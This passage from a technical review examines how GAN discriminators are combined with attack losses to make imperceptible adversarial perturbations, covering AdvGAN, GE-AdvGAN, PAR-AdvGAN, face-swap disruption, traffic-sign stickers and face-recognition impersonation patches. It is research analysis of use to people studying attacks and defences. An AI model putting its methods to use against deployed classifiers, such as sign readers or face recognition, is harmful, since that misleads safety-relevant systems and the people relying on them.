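A discriminator with 1×1 regions compares only the colours of individual pixels. According to the code comments, it encourages a greater variety of colours but has no effect on how they are arranged. It could detect the checkerboard or the random grain described earlier only if they produced colours that are rare in clean photographs.

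The step from 1×1 to 16×16 accounts for almost the whole gain, and the difference between 16×16 and 70×70 is too small to support a strong conclusion. The low score at 286×286 may have little to do with the size of the region. By the formula above, two more layers with a stride of 2 enlarge the region from 70 to 142 and then to 286 pixels, so the largest discriminator is also deeper and has more weights. Either difference could have made it harder to train.

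The test concerns image synthesis, and its results do not transfer directly to attacks. A generator that starts from labels has to produce the cars and the road, and the score depends on whether another network can recognise them. An attack starts from a photograph that already contains them. The test did not measure whether a discriminator could detect faint grain added to the photograph.

A test on faces gives a better idea of what changes with region size. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Face Transfer with Generative Adversarial Network*, transferred expressions and head movements from a video of one person to images of another, at 128 by 128 pixels. They trained each generator against two patch discriminators:

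- Two discriminators with 97×97 regions, nearly the size of the image, produced noisy and distorted faces when the source's head was in a position that the target person's video did not contain.
- Two with 42×42 regions allowed the new head positions but let the eyes and the face deform, since neither discriminator covered the whole face.
- One of each size gave the best results, although Xu and colleagues had to tune the balance between them carefully.

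The results were judged from selected video frames, with no measurements reported, so they are weak evidence for any particular region size. They do illustrate a trade-off. A discriminator that judges large regions can penalise an unusual but acceptable image because the training set contains nothing like it, while one that judges small regions cannot detect that the parts fit together badly. The first problem is probably milder for an attack, because the perturbed photograph stays close to an existing one.

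Spacing out a kernel's weights also enlarges the regions without adding layers, because the same number of weights covers a wider area. Sun and Wu (2019) added such kernels in *Learning Spatial Pyramid Attentive Pooling in Image Synthesis and Image-to-Image Translation*. Their generated faces improved, with FID falling from 25.42 to 18.47, but they had also changed the generator, so the wider discriminator may not explain the improvement.

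### Removing detail instead of adding it

Isola and colleagues trained the pix2pix generator with both a PatchGAN discriminator and a penalty on the average absolute difference between each generated photograph and the real one. The penalty gets the broad layout right, but when several sharp textures are equally plausible, the generator can keep its expected penalty low by producing a blur somewhere between them. Blurred regions are easy to tell from real ones, so the discriminator pushed the generator to add sharp texture.

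In an attack, the discriminator has to push the generator to remove detail rather than add it, because the clean photograph already has all its natural detail and the perturbation adds more that does not belong there. The same five layers can do both jobs because the architecture favours neither sharpness nor smoothness. The training images determine which way the discriminator pushes.

The best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p and q are how common a region is in clean and in perturbed images. It gives grainy sky 0.01 if such sky is 99 times as common in perturbed images, and gives equally grainy gravel about 0.5 if such gravel is about as common in both. The discriminator therefore penalises local texture that is unusual in clean images, rather than high frequency as such. Because grain in gravel is hard to detect both statistically and by eye, the discriminator can learn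 something close to masking without a formula for human vision.

A discriminator's output does not always match what a person would notice, however. It can penalise a faint regularity that no person would notice if that regularity is rare in clean photographs, and it can accept a visible pattern that is common in them. For example, it may accept a soft dark patch in the sky that resembles a cloud. A stranger may also take the patch for a cloud, but someone who knows the original will see it immediately. If many of the clean training images are noisy night shots, the discriminator will penalise grain less.

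Researchers have disputed whether a discriminator can detect fine patterns at all, because its strided layers discard resolution. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) tested this without a generator. The experiment changed the pixel values of 64 by 64 images directly, following only the discriminator's gradient, and checked how closely the results approached ten target images. Any remaining error therefore came from the training signal and not from the limits of a generator.

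Some targets were artificial images with two equally strong groups of frequencies, one low and one high. The adjustable images acquired both groups at about the same pace, so the discriminator could detect high frequencies. It struggled with weak frequencies, whether high or low. High frequencies are weak in natural photographs, which makes it look as if the discriminator overlooks fine detail.

If this carries over to attacks, a discriminator will detect some perturbations more easily than others with the same norm. At 8 levels on a 224×224 image, the checkerboard has all its strength in one frequency, with a magnitude of 8. Random grain spreads the same strength over 50,176 frequencies, with a typical magnitude of about 0.036 each. The checkerboard should then be easier to detect and remove than the grain. This is a conjecture, because Schwarz and colleagues tested a whole-image discriminator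 and did not add perturbations to photographs.

Their measurements also show how imprecise the training signal can be. On photographs of faces, guidance from a discriminator with strided layers produced images with a PSNR of 25.5 decibels against their targets. This is a typical error of about 13.5 levels, more than the common budget of 8. With a discriminator that did not reduce resolution, the PSNR was 28.1 decibels. Generators trained on the exact pixel values reached between 34.9 and 42.4 decibels, but their task was easier.

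Reducing the resolution also added artefacts, and none of the convolutional discriminators that Schwarz and colleagues tested gave a training signal free of them. The PatchGAN has three layers with a stride of 2, so its gradients can be uneven too. With a kernel of weights (a, b, c, d) and a stride of 2, every pixel in a row lies under two kernel positions, but the gradient still alternates between a + c and b + d unless training makes the two sums equal. A discriminator intended to remove a fine grid from the perturbation can therefore introduce a faint one through its gradient.

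### With or without the clean original

The realism term measures naturalness if the discriminator receives only the perturbed image, and fidelity to the original if it also receives the clean image.

A discriminator that receives only single images can compare only the clean and perturbed collections as a whole. Once their distributions match, even the best discriminator can only output 0.5, and the generator can make them match with a nonzero δ. Suppose a collection contains every scene at two exposures, one 8 levels brighter than the other. A generator that brightens each darker copy by 8 levels and darkens each brighter copy by 8 changes every pixel of every photograph, but its output is the same collection, so the discriminator can't detect the change.

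However, an attack would fail if its perturbed images had exactly the same distribution as the clean ones. A small perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same, and the classifier would be wrong on the same share of both sets. Any attack that raises the error rate therefore leaves a statistical difference between the two sets, and it can pass a discriminator only if the discriminator fails to detect that difference.

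By design, a patch discriminator misses some differences between perturbed and clean images. It compares the distribution of regions, which a generator can match without matching the distribution of whole images. A perturbed photograph might combine ordinary regions in a way that clean photographs rarely do, and a classifier that uses the whole image could still misclassify it. In principle, a patch discriminator therefore constrains an attacker less than a whole-image discriminator does.

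The original pix2pix discriminator receives two images. O'Reilly's *Discriminator architecture* describes stacking them into one input with six colour channels instead of three. In translation, the second image, such as a map of labels, prevents the generator from producing a convincing photograph of the wrong scene. Many different photographs fit the same map, so the discriminator cannot recognise a generated one just by comparing it with the map.

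In an attack, this second input instead lets the discriminator isolate the perturbation. A clean pair is x and an identical copy, and a perturbed pair is x and x + δ. A first-layer kernel can weight one image's red value by 1 and the other's by −1, which subtracts them and leaves only the perturbation. The best discriminator outputs 1 when the difference is zero and 0 when it is not. It can detect any nonzero δ, however natural the result looks, so the generator can obtain an output of 1 only by leaving the image unchanged.

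Real networks respond more gradually, and their scores tend to fall as the difference grows. The discriminator then acts much like a penalty on the distance between the two images, which a program could compute without training a second network. It also loses the benefit of masking, because the subtraction removes the picture and leaves grain in gravel as easy to detect as grain in the sky.

An attacker who wants a perturbed photograph to pass as ordinary has reason to leave the original out of the discriminator's input. If the photograph needs to withstand comparison with the original, the attacker has reason to include it, or to use a simple distance between the two images instead of a discriminator. A compromise would be to pair each original with a lightly compressed or resized copy during training, so that clean pairs also differ a little and the discriminator has to learn which differences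 are ordinary.

Even for single images, an output near 0.5 may mean only that this particular discriminator no longer detects a difference between the two distributions, not that they match. Schwarz and colleagues examined faces from StyleGAN2, a generator that was trained against a discriminator and is known for realistic portraits. A simple classifier that used only the strength of the highest frequencies distinguished generated faces from real ones with 99% accuracy. After further training of the generator with a second discriminator for frequencies, the classifier was still 94% accurate.

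### Large patterns and meaning

A patch discriminator can miss an error that is wider than the regions it scores. For example, a perturbation of a 224×224 photograph might change smoothly from −8 levels at the left edge to +8 at the right. Any region 70 pixels wide contains a change of about 5 levels, which looks like slightly uneven lighting, and no single region contains the full 16-level difference.

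Sharma and colleagues tested low-frequency perturbations on both sides of this limit. The 19-pixel ripples in their stricter version would repeat more than three times within a 70×70 region, so a discriminator could learn to detect them. The broadest waves completed only half a cycle across the entire image. A patch discriminator would probably suppress the ripples more than the broadest waves, and so might push a generator from fine grain towards broad shading.

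Such shading may not make an image look less natural, since real photographs vary in lighting. Other large-scale errors do, even when every small region remains plausible. For example, a shadow can fall in the wrong direction, or the left half of a face can be warmer in colour than the right.

A patch discriminator also may not detect changes to an image's meaning, and larger patches would not necessarily fix this. The discriminator learns whatever distinguishes clean from perturbed images, which includes the meaning of a road sign only if that helps tell them apart. If an attack changed the 3 on a speed-limit sign to an 8 in clean, evenly lit paint, the texture would look ordinary and the patch scores could stay high. A change that large would exceed a budget of 8/255, so this problem rarely arises with small budgets. Without a tight budget, a patch discriminator alone would not stop the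 generator from changing what the picture shows.

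## How a generator is trained against a classifier and a discriminator

The signal that trains a generator to perturb an image has to come from the classifier under attack. A discriminator can't provide it, because an unchanged photograph already looks natural. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, combined signals from a classifier and a discriminator in AdvGAN, an early design that later researchers have often modified.

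### The AdvGAN objective

The generator G receives a clean image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which is the δ of the earlier sections. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

L_adv is the attack loss. In the experiments, it is the classifier's highest score for any label other than the attacker's target, minus its score for the target, with a minimum of 0. If the target is "8" and a perturbed 3 gets its highest score, 5.3, for "3" and 2.1 for "8", the loss is 3.2. Once "8" has the highest score, the loss is 0 and L_adv no longer affects the generator's training on that image.

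L_GAN is the usual min-max loss, applied to perturbed images:

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

The discriminator D receives one image at a time, without the original, so this term penalises unnatural images. Xiao and colleagues take the clean images from the original's own class, so a perturbed 3 has to resemble other 3s. In their experiments, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors. The discriminator learns to output 1 for clean images and 0 for perturbed ones, while the generator learns to bring the output for perturbed images closer to 1.

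L_hinge limits the size of the perturbation:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

The size penalty is zero while the perturbation's L2 norm is at most c, a limit the user chooses, and grows by 1 for each unit above that. The weights α and β set how much realism and size count relative to the attack. The paper gives no values for α, β or c, so a reader cannot tell how strong the realism term was.

### One round of training

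A typical round has five steps:

1. The program draws a batch of clean images (128 in AdvGAN), and the generator outputs a perturbation for each.
2. The program feeds clean and perturbed images to the discriminator and updates its weights to separate them better.
3. It feeds the perturbed images to the classifier and the updated discriminator, and computes the three terms of the objective.
4. It works backwards through both networks to find how each pixel value would have to change to lower each term, and adds up these gradients using the weights α and β.
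5. It passes the sum back to the generator and updates the generator's weights.

The classifier stays fixed throughout training, but the discriminator changes every round, so grain it failed to detect in one round may raise the generator's loss in the next.

An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can use a surrogate in step 3. Xiao and colleagues first trained a surrogate on the target's outputs for clean images alone, and 30.7% of the resulting attacks succeeded against one classifier of handwritten digits. When they kept retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs for the generator's latest perturbed images, the success rate rose to 93.4%.

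### Whether AdvGAN used patches

Xiao and colleagues write only that their generator and discriminator have architectures similar to those in the image-to-image translation literature, and cite pix2pix among others. The default pix2pix discriminator is a PatchGAN with regions of 70 by 70 pixels, but they do not give a patch size or say that their discriminator classifies regions separately.

Even if AdvGAN used the default layers, most of its experiments would not have tested patches. MNIST's images of handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, and the five convolutions shrink them to 14, 7, 3, 2 and finally 1 position across, so the discriminator would produce a single output for the whole digit. Only the experiment on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels would have had a grid of outputs, 35 by 35. AdvGAN is therefore good evidence about how a discriminator and an attack loss work together, though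 it offers little evidence about patches.

### Soft and hard bounds

The hinge is a soft bound, so the generator can exceed it but incurs a penalty. Suppose that each extra unit of L2 norm above c lowers the attack loss by 0.3. Exceeding c then lowers the total loss if β = 0.2, so the perturbation grows, but not if β = 0.5. The hinge also barely limits the change to any individual pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 5 would let 25 values change from black to white.

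A hard bound, such as the clipping in PGD, allows no exceptions. Xiao and colleagues report their results under hard L∞ bounds of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. No term of the objective enforces these bounds, and they do not explain how they imposed them. *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN* (Karantonis, 2020), an unofficial reimplementation, has separate settings for the largest change to a pixel and for c.

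With both in place, the hinge may have no effect. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 MNIST digit changes by 0.3, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, so a hinge with c above 8.4 is always zero.

Clipping a generator's output can also block gradients during training. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe a similar effect in an attack that follows the gradient until a value reaches the L∞ limit, then ignores that value's gradient while the others continue to move. If a generator's raw output for a pixel is 12 and ε is 8, the clipped value is 8, and small changes to the raw output don't alter it. A change of 5 might score better with the discriminator, but the discriminator's gradient cannot pass through the clipped value. The raw output can return to within the limit only if gradients from other pixels change the weights they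 share.

A smooth limit such as 8 × tanh(u/8), where u is the raw output, still passes about 18% of the gradient at u = 12. Poursaeed and colleagues scaled the output instead of clipping it, but with scaling, a single peak weakens the perturbation everywhere. If one raw value is 16 and the rest are 6, scaling the peak down to 8 halves the rest to 3, while clipping at 8 leaves them at 6.

### How the gradients conflict

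Suppose a perturbation consists of a change of size a in a smooth region, such as sky, and a change of size b in a textured region, such as gravel. The classifier makes the error once a + b reaches 1. The discriminator detects changes to the sky more easily, so its penalty is 4a² + b².

An equal split of 0.5 and 0.5 costs 1.25. Moving some of the change from the sky to the gravel lowers the cost until a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, where it reaches its minimum of 0.80. The attack is as strong as before, but its largest change has grown from 0.5 to 0.8. A hard cap on each change can rule this out:

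| Cap on each change | Best split (a, b) | Discriminator's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | None | Attack impossible |

At a cap of 0.5, the discriminator has no influence because only one split of the change still fools the classifier. An L2 penalty also counteracts the discriminator. It favours the equal split, which has an L2 norm of 0.71, over the more natural one, which has a norm of 0.82, and the equal split puts more of the change in the sky.

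Training, however, weighs the attack loss against the discriminator's cost rather than imposing a + b = 1 as a condition. Let the attack loss be 1 − a − b until the attack succeeds and 0 afterwards, and give the discriminator's cost a weight of α = 0.5. At a = b = 0.4, the attack loss pushes both changes up with a strength of 1, while the discriminator pushes a down with a strength of 1.6 and b down with a strength of 0.4. The sky therefore becomes cleaner and the gravel noisier, until training settles at a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

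With α = 1, the forces balance at a = 0.125 and b = 0.5, which add up to only 0.625, so the attack fails. It can succeed only at weights up to 0.625. A cap of 0.6 halves that limit to about 0.31, because the sky then has to change more.

A realism term can therefore redistribute a perturbation without weakening the attack, provided that textured regions have room for more change and α is small enough. A larger α weakens the attack. Across many photographs, as α increases, the attack should fail first on the images that need the most change, so its success rate should fall gradually.

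A real classifier is also more sensitive to changes in some parts of an image than in others. If it were three times as sensitive to the sky, so that the attack needed 3a + b = 1, the best split would be about a = 0.23 and b = 0.31. A much larger share of the change would then be in the sky, where people notice it.

### The MNIST ablation

An ablation removes part of a system to see what that part contributed. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN on MNIST with three different losses and the same L∞ bound of 0.3:

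| Training loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack loss + L2 norm | 86.2% |
| Attack loss + hinge | 91.1% |
| Attack loss + hinge + discriminator | 98.3% |

Adding the discriminator cut the share of failed attacks from 8.9% to 1.7%. This is surprising because rewarding realism restricts the generator. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's success rates may be high because its images look closer to real ones. But the MNIST classifiers they attacked labelled at least 99% of clean digits correctly, so resembling a clean digit doesn't explain why a classifier would make an error.

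If training had found the best possible generator for each loss, with the same β and c, the generator trained without a discriminator would have the lowest possible sum of attack loss and weighted hinge. Adding the discriminator could then lower the attack loss only by raising the hinge, which means a larger L2 norm. This may have happened, since the more natural split in the two-region example had the larger norm, but it can't be checked because the paper does not report perturbation sizes under the three losses.

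The other possibility is that training did not find the best generator. The discriminator's gradient may have led the generator out of a poor solution, or kept it from fitting the training digits too closely. In either case, the gain would come from easier training, and another method might achieve it without a discriminator. Chance could also have contributed, because two training runs with the same loss can give different results, and the paper reports one number per loss.

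MNIST limits what the result can show. Its digits are light strokes on a plain black background, with no texture such as gravel or foliage to hide noise. A bound of 0.3 is about 76 pixel levels, nearly ten times the common bound of 8. Xiao and colleagues observed that, in attacks without access to the target's gradients, the perturbation somewhat highlighted the original digit. A discriminator should encourage this, because brighter strokes look more natural than a speckled background. However, their ablation of the three losses measured only attack strength, not naturalness or fidelity.

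It also conflicts with the findings of Poursaeed and colleagues, who got worse results with a discriminator loss. However, their perturbations were universal and could not adapt to each image, whereas AdvGAN's can adapt to the strokes of a digit.

Comparisons with other attacks do not isolate the discriminator's effect either, because the methods differ in many other ways. Xiao and colleagues built attacks on ordinary classifiers and tested them on 15 adversarially trained classifiers. AdvGAN beat both the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 14 of them, with success rates between 5.6% and 29.5%.

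AdvGAN also took first place in a public contest to attack a robust MNIST classifier without access to its gradients. The often-quoted figure of 92.76% is the classifier's accuracy under attack, so about 7% of the attacks worked. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly gives it as the attack success rate.

### The human study

Xiao and colleagues tested realism on larger photographs. They took 100 images from an ImageNet-compatible collection and perturbed each one, within an L∞ bound of 0.01, so that Inception v3 would give it a randomly chosen wrong label. Every attack succeeded. Fifty online workers saw pairs of clean and perturbed images for two seconds each, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. In 500 choices, they picked the perturbed image 49.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

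Wiyatno and colleagues repeat the conclusion that people cannot tell AdvGAN's images from real ones, but the AdvGAN study does not fully support it. The study reports a margin of error of 1.96 percentage points, but 500 independent choices would give a 95% margin of about 4.4 points. The true rate could be as low as 45%, as we would expect if the workers spotted one perturbation in ten and guessed the rest.

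The result still suggests that most of the perturbations were hard to see at a glance, but the study doesn't show that the discriminator was the reason. A bound of 0.01 is about 2.6 pixel levels, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 40 decibels. In the face study by Xu and colleagues, viewers usually failed to identify the perturbed photograph even at 4 levels. A perturbation trained without a realism term might have been equally hard to see at 0.01, but the workers never saw one. In a fair test, they would see perturbations made with and without the discriminator, at the same success rate and with a bound large enough that noise is normally visible.

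The 100% success rate also needs an explanation, because the untargeted generator of Poursaeed and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 only 85.3% of the time with a budget of 7 levels. AdvGAN had less than half that budget and had to make the classifier output particular labels. When Karantonis tried to reproduce the experiment, the classifier still labelled 70% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with about 95% of the clean ones. He guessed that the original generator had trained on additional ImageNet data, or that the classifier had trained only on the contest images. His code may have worked less well, but Xiao and colleagues do not say which photographs they used to train this generator, and fooling a classifier on 100 training images is much easier than fooling it on new ones.

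### How training can fail

A discriminator that learns too quickly can stop influencing the generator, because the min-max loss is nearly flat for images that the discriminator confidently rejects. The attack loss then determines nearly the whole update, just when the generator's images look most altered. A squared-error loss avoids this if the discriminator's output does not pass through a sigmoid, because the gradient at an output of 0.01 then has a magnitude of about 2.

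A strong realism gradient carries the opposite risk. If α is too large, the perturbation can shrink until the attack fails, because the easiest way to fool a good discriminator is to leave the image unchanged. At δ = 0, the perturbed and clean images are identical, so the hinge is zero and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Only the attack loss then pushes the generator to change the image. This risk follows from the formulas, but Xiao and colleagues do not report that it occurred.

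Penalising the plain L2 norm makes the problem worse. Even when δ is tiny, each unit added to its norm adds 1 to the penalty, so a perturbation is worth making only if it lowers the attack loss by more than 1 per unit. The hinge adds no penalty when the norm is below c, which may partly explain why it outperformed the L2 norm in the MNIST ablation.

Generators can also collapse to nearly the same output for every input. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (2017) tried GAN-style training to rewrite spam so that a text classifier would miss it. It reports that the generator collapsed under every training scheme, and that starting with easier examples only delayed this. Text is a harder case than images because a generator cannot change a word by a small amount and follow the gradient. But Poursaeed and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in images. Their generator could adapt its perturbation to each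 photograph, yet it converged to simple patterns that fooled the classifier on most of them. Such a pattern cannot adjust to avoid smooth areas that differ between photographs, such as the sky in one and a wall in another.

The discriminator is also a neural network, so small perturbations can fool it too. According to *Adversarial symmetric GANs* (2019), an ordinary discriminator is extremely vulnerable to them, and its gradient contains noise that gives the generator little information about real images. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) also links unstable training to adversarial noise in the discriminator. In an attack, the generator could learn a pattern that fools both the classifier and the discriminator but is still visible to people. Retraining the discriminator every round counters each such pattern only after the generator has found it.

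The remedy in *Adversarial symmetric GANs* is to perturb real images and train the discriminator to still classify them as real. This improved image generation on several datasets, but it is hard to apply to AdvGAN, whose discriminator has to classify slightly perturbed photographs as altered. The two training goals conflict if both kinds of perturbation are about the same size.

### What GE-AdvGAN and PAR-AdvGAN changed

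Both successors aim to make perturbations transfer better between classifiers. In GE-AdvGAN, Zhu and colleagues change only the gradient of the attack loss. They make ten altered copies of each perturbed image by adding random noise and randomly rescaling its frequencies. They then average the classifier's gradients over the copies and keep only the sign of the average for each pixel value. They leave the discriminator unchanged, reasoning that it does not assess how well the attack works.

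As in other sign-based attacks, the attack loss then pushes equally hard on every pixel value. Unlike the push from AdvGAN's own attack loss, this push doesn't fade once the attack has succeeded. Keeping smooth regions clean therefore depends entirely on the discriminator and the size penalty.

When Inception-v3 supplied the gradients and ε was 16, average success across seven classifiers rose from 40.0% for AdvGAN to 81.2% for GE-AdvGAN. The mean change per value fell from 15.2 levels to 13.9. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a gain in authenticity, but PSNR rose by only about half a decibel, from 24.3 to 24.9.

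The figure of 15.2 is more informative because, if 16 was a hard limit, it means that at most a tenth of the values in AdvGAN's images changed by less than 8 levels. The perturbation was close to its limit almost everywhere, as in the two-region example with a cap of 0.5, so the discriminator could have moved very little of the change out of smooth areas. It could still have influenced whether each value increased or decreased.

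PAR-AdvGAN (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds the perturbation in several steps. At each step, the generator receives the current image and the clean original, and adds a further change. Zhang and colleagues found that passing an image through AdvGAN repeatedly made the perturbation grow rapidly, because the generator treated each result as a new image. They added one L2 penalty on the change at each step and another on the total distance from the original. The program also clips each result.

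They chose squared errors for the discriminator too, after finding that the gradient of log(1 − D) could explode when D was close to 1. They present this as a departure from AdvGAN, whose objective is written with logarithms, but Xiao and colleagues had already used squared errors in their AdvGAN experiments.

With Inception-v3 as the source model, PAR-AdvGAN reached an average success rate of 55.6% at a perturbation of 8.29 levels, while AdvGAN reached 31.0% at 8.41. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, however, AdvGAN's strongest setting reached 73.7% and PAR-AdvGAN's reached 57.2%. AdvGAN's perturbation is listed as larger there, at 12.59 levels against 10.83. But Zhang and colleagues list the same three perturbation sizes, to four decimal places, for AdvGAN and the fast gradient sign method, so at least one of those entries is probably a copying error.

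Neither paper includes a version of its method trained without the discriminator, so the gains don't show what the discriminator contributes. The two papers' results do suggest how much AdvGAN's performance varies. With ResNet-50 as the source, its average success fell from 27.7% to 17.3% when the perturbation grew from 9.15 to 10.40 levels. Zhu and colleagues report that AdvGAN attacks built on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 36.5% of the time, with a mean change of 15.2 levels. Zhang and colleagues report 65.9% for the same pair of classifiers with a perturbation of only 10.26 levels, on a different set of 1,000 images. The discriminator's gain in the MNIST ablation was 7.2 points, much less than the 29.4-point gap between these two AdvGAN results.

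## What later attacks show about adding a discriminator

A researcher can measure what a discriminator contributes by training the same attack with and without the discriminator's loss and reporting attack success and image quality for both. Researchers have often skipped this comparison. The closest one for a patch discriminator comes from a system that pastes altered content into photographs of faces, a different task from adding a faint perturbation to a whole image.

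### Perturbations that protect photographs

A face-swapping model puts the face from one photograph onto the person in a second. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations*, perturb the second photograph so that the swap comes out visibly distorted. They want to protect people from misuse of their photographs, but the training problem is the same as in an attack, because the perturbation has to disrupt a model without spoiling the picture.

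Their system turns the photograph into a grid of features and uses a wavelet transform to separate coarse structure from fine detail. A generator produces a perturbation from the coarse part alone, and a decoder then rebuilds the photograph with the perturbation in it. Training minimises

L = 5 L_rec + 0.05 L_adv + L_swap

L_rec is the L2 distance between the perturbed photograph and the clean one. L_adv comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish the two. L_swap decreases as the distance grows between the swaps made from the perturbed and clean photographs.

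The discriminator's weight of 0.05 is small next to a weight of 5, but the two weights multiply quantities on different scales. If the discriminator outputs 0.5, −log D is 0.69, and multiplying by the weight gives about 0.035. The average distance between the two swaps was 0.041 for SimSwap, one of the face-swapping models tested. If training used the same average, the discriminator's term and the attack's term were about the same size. Their gradients could still have differed a great deal, so the weights alone don't show how much influence the discriminator had.

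Huang and colleagues describe the discriminator as a binary classifier with three convolutional blocks. Such a network can produce either a single output or a grid of outputs, so the study is not evidence about patch discriminators in particular.

They did train a version without the discriminator, but they compare the two versions only in pictures and give no success rate, PSNR or SSIM for the version without it. They judge the photographs to be much better with the discriminator. From the pictures alone, it is unclear whether the discriminator hid the perturbation better or made it weaker. If it made the perturbation weaker, turning down the amplitude might have improved the photographs just as much.

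The amplitude is the largest change that the system allows, and for this Huang and colleagues do give numbers. They tested six amplitudes against SimSwap on a collection of celebrity portraits:

| Amplitude | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.68 | 0.994 | 0.09% |
| 0.02 | 42.15 | 0.987 | 0.17% |
| 0.03 | 40.56 | 0.964 | 23.59% |
| 0.04 | 39.96 | 0.952 | 50.64% |
| 0.05 | 38.93 | 0.940 | 80.65% |
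| 0.06 | 36.77 | 0.928 | 83.58% |

The table supports their choice of 0.05 for the amplitude. Going from 0.04 to 0.05 raises the success rate by 30 points and lowers SSIM by 0.012, while going from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers SSIM by the same amount and raises the success rate by only 3 points. But the system included the discriminator at every amplitude. To show the discriminator's effect, the study would need the same table for the version without it, so that readers could compare image quality at equal success rates.

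The PSNR figures suggest that the realism terms could have shaped the perturbations. An amplitude of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 13 pixel levels, but a PSNR of 38.93 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 3 levels. The AdvGAN perturbations that Zhu and colleagues measured were close to their limit almost everywhere. Here most values are far below the limit, so training could put the larger changes where they are least visible. Either the discriminator or the penalty on L2 distance could have kept most of the changes small.

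The success rates are also hard to interpret, because it is unclear how distorted a "successful" swap has to be. Huang and colleagues count a photograph as protected if the distance between the two swaps exceeds 0.05, but their figures for DF-RAP, a rival method, don't fit that threshold. They report a success rate of 97.64% against SimSwap on a second collection of faces, with an average distance of 0.0474. If 97.64% of the distances were above 0.05, the average would have to be at least 0.0488. They may have calculated the success rate from a different distance than the one they list.

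### Adversarial stickers

An adversarial sticker is a visible pattern that covers a small part of an image and changes a model's output. Researchers call it an "adversarial patch", but the term is unrelated to the patches of a patch discriminator. They began training stickers against discriminators soon after AdvGAN.

*Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes PS-GAN, which makes stickers that resemble graffiti on traffic signs. The generator takes a simple drawing and returns an altered version, 16 by 16 pixels. The program pastes this onto a 128 by 128 pixel photograph of a sign, at a spot that strongly affects a classifier's decision. The discriminator's last layer has one output, so it gives the whole image a single score.

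Liu and colleagues report no version of the attack without the discriminator. They varied how far a sticker could depart from the original drawing. The target classifier labelled 89.5% of the signs correctly without stickers and 85.6% with the unaltered drawings on them. Accuracy fell to 12.5% under a tight limit on the alteration and to 1.5% under a loose limit, but under the loose limit the stickers no longer looked much like drawings. This trade-off between attack strength and appearance comes from the penalty on distance from the drawing, not from the discriminator.

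The clean examples for PS-GAN's discriminator are photographs with no sticker, so it rewards stickers that blend into the sign. But the stated aim is a sticker that people would take for ordinary graffiti, and only the distance penalty serves that aim directly. If the clean examples had been signs with unaltered drawings on them, the discriminator could have learned what ordinary graffiti looks like.

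*Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-Guided Adversarial Inpainting* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses an explicit PatchGAN in an attack meant to make a face-recognition model mistake one person for another. A first network fills a rectangle in the attacker's photograph with content based on the target person's face. A second network, APR-Net, refines the rectangle so that it blends in. APR-Net's training combines an attack loss, the PatchGAN's loss and three terms that penalise distance from a reference image, LPIPS distance from the original, and abrupt colour changes at the rectangle's border.

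Li and colleagues retrained the system with one term missing at a time. They built the attacks with the gradients of one face-recognition model, ArcFace, and tested them on others, including CosFace:

| Version | Success on CosFace | FID |
|---|---|---|
| First network only | 34.5–37.5% | 85.3–86.7 |
| Both networks, no patch discriminator | 32.4% | 79.4 |
| Both networks, with patch discriminator | 37.1–40.6% | 70.5–72.8 |

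The ranges cover three collections of faces. Whichever collection is the right comparison, removing the patch discriminator lowered attack success by at least 4.7 points and worsened FID by at least 6.6. On a third model, FaceNet, success was 37.7% without the discriminator and at least 42.3% with it. The second network improved the images but weakened the attack when used without the discriminator. Adding the discriminator improved the images further, and the attack recovered.

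The discriminator therefore seems to have strengthened the attack, as in AdvGAN's test on handwritten digits. For faces, a plausible reason is that face-recognition models rely on features that real faces have. A more convincing piece of the target person's face may therefore be more likely to be recognized as that person, even by a model whose gradients the attacker never used. Li and colleagues likewise argue that unnatural patterns limit transfer. If so, realism and attack strength partly depend on the same features. The same is not true of faint grain on a photograph of a dog, because the grain does not need to look like anything.

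The ablation reports only one result for each version, with no repeated training runs to show how much of the difference is chance. The benefit also isn't specific to patch discriminators. The first network trains against StyleGAN's discriminator, which scores the whole image. Success on FaceNet was 32.6% without this discriminator, compared with 37.4% to 43.0% for versions that kept it.

Results on stickers carry over only partly to perturbations of whole images, mainly because a sticker's pixels can take any value. Training against a discriminator can therefore replace a sticker's noise with plausible content such as skin or an eyebrow. A perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 8 levels cannot replace anything in the picture, so training can only make it smoother or move it to places where people are less likely to notice it.

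A sticker also has an edge, where mismatched colour or texture is a local flaw that a patch discriminator can detect. Removing that flaw need not weaken the attack, which can rely on the sticker's interior. A perturbation of the whole image has no edge, and the grain that makes it visible may also be what misleads the classifier. APR-Net is therefore fair evidence that a patch discriminator and an attack loss can work together, but its gains in FID and attack success do not show what the same discriminator would do under a budget of 8/255.

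### One discriminator weighed against another

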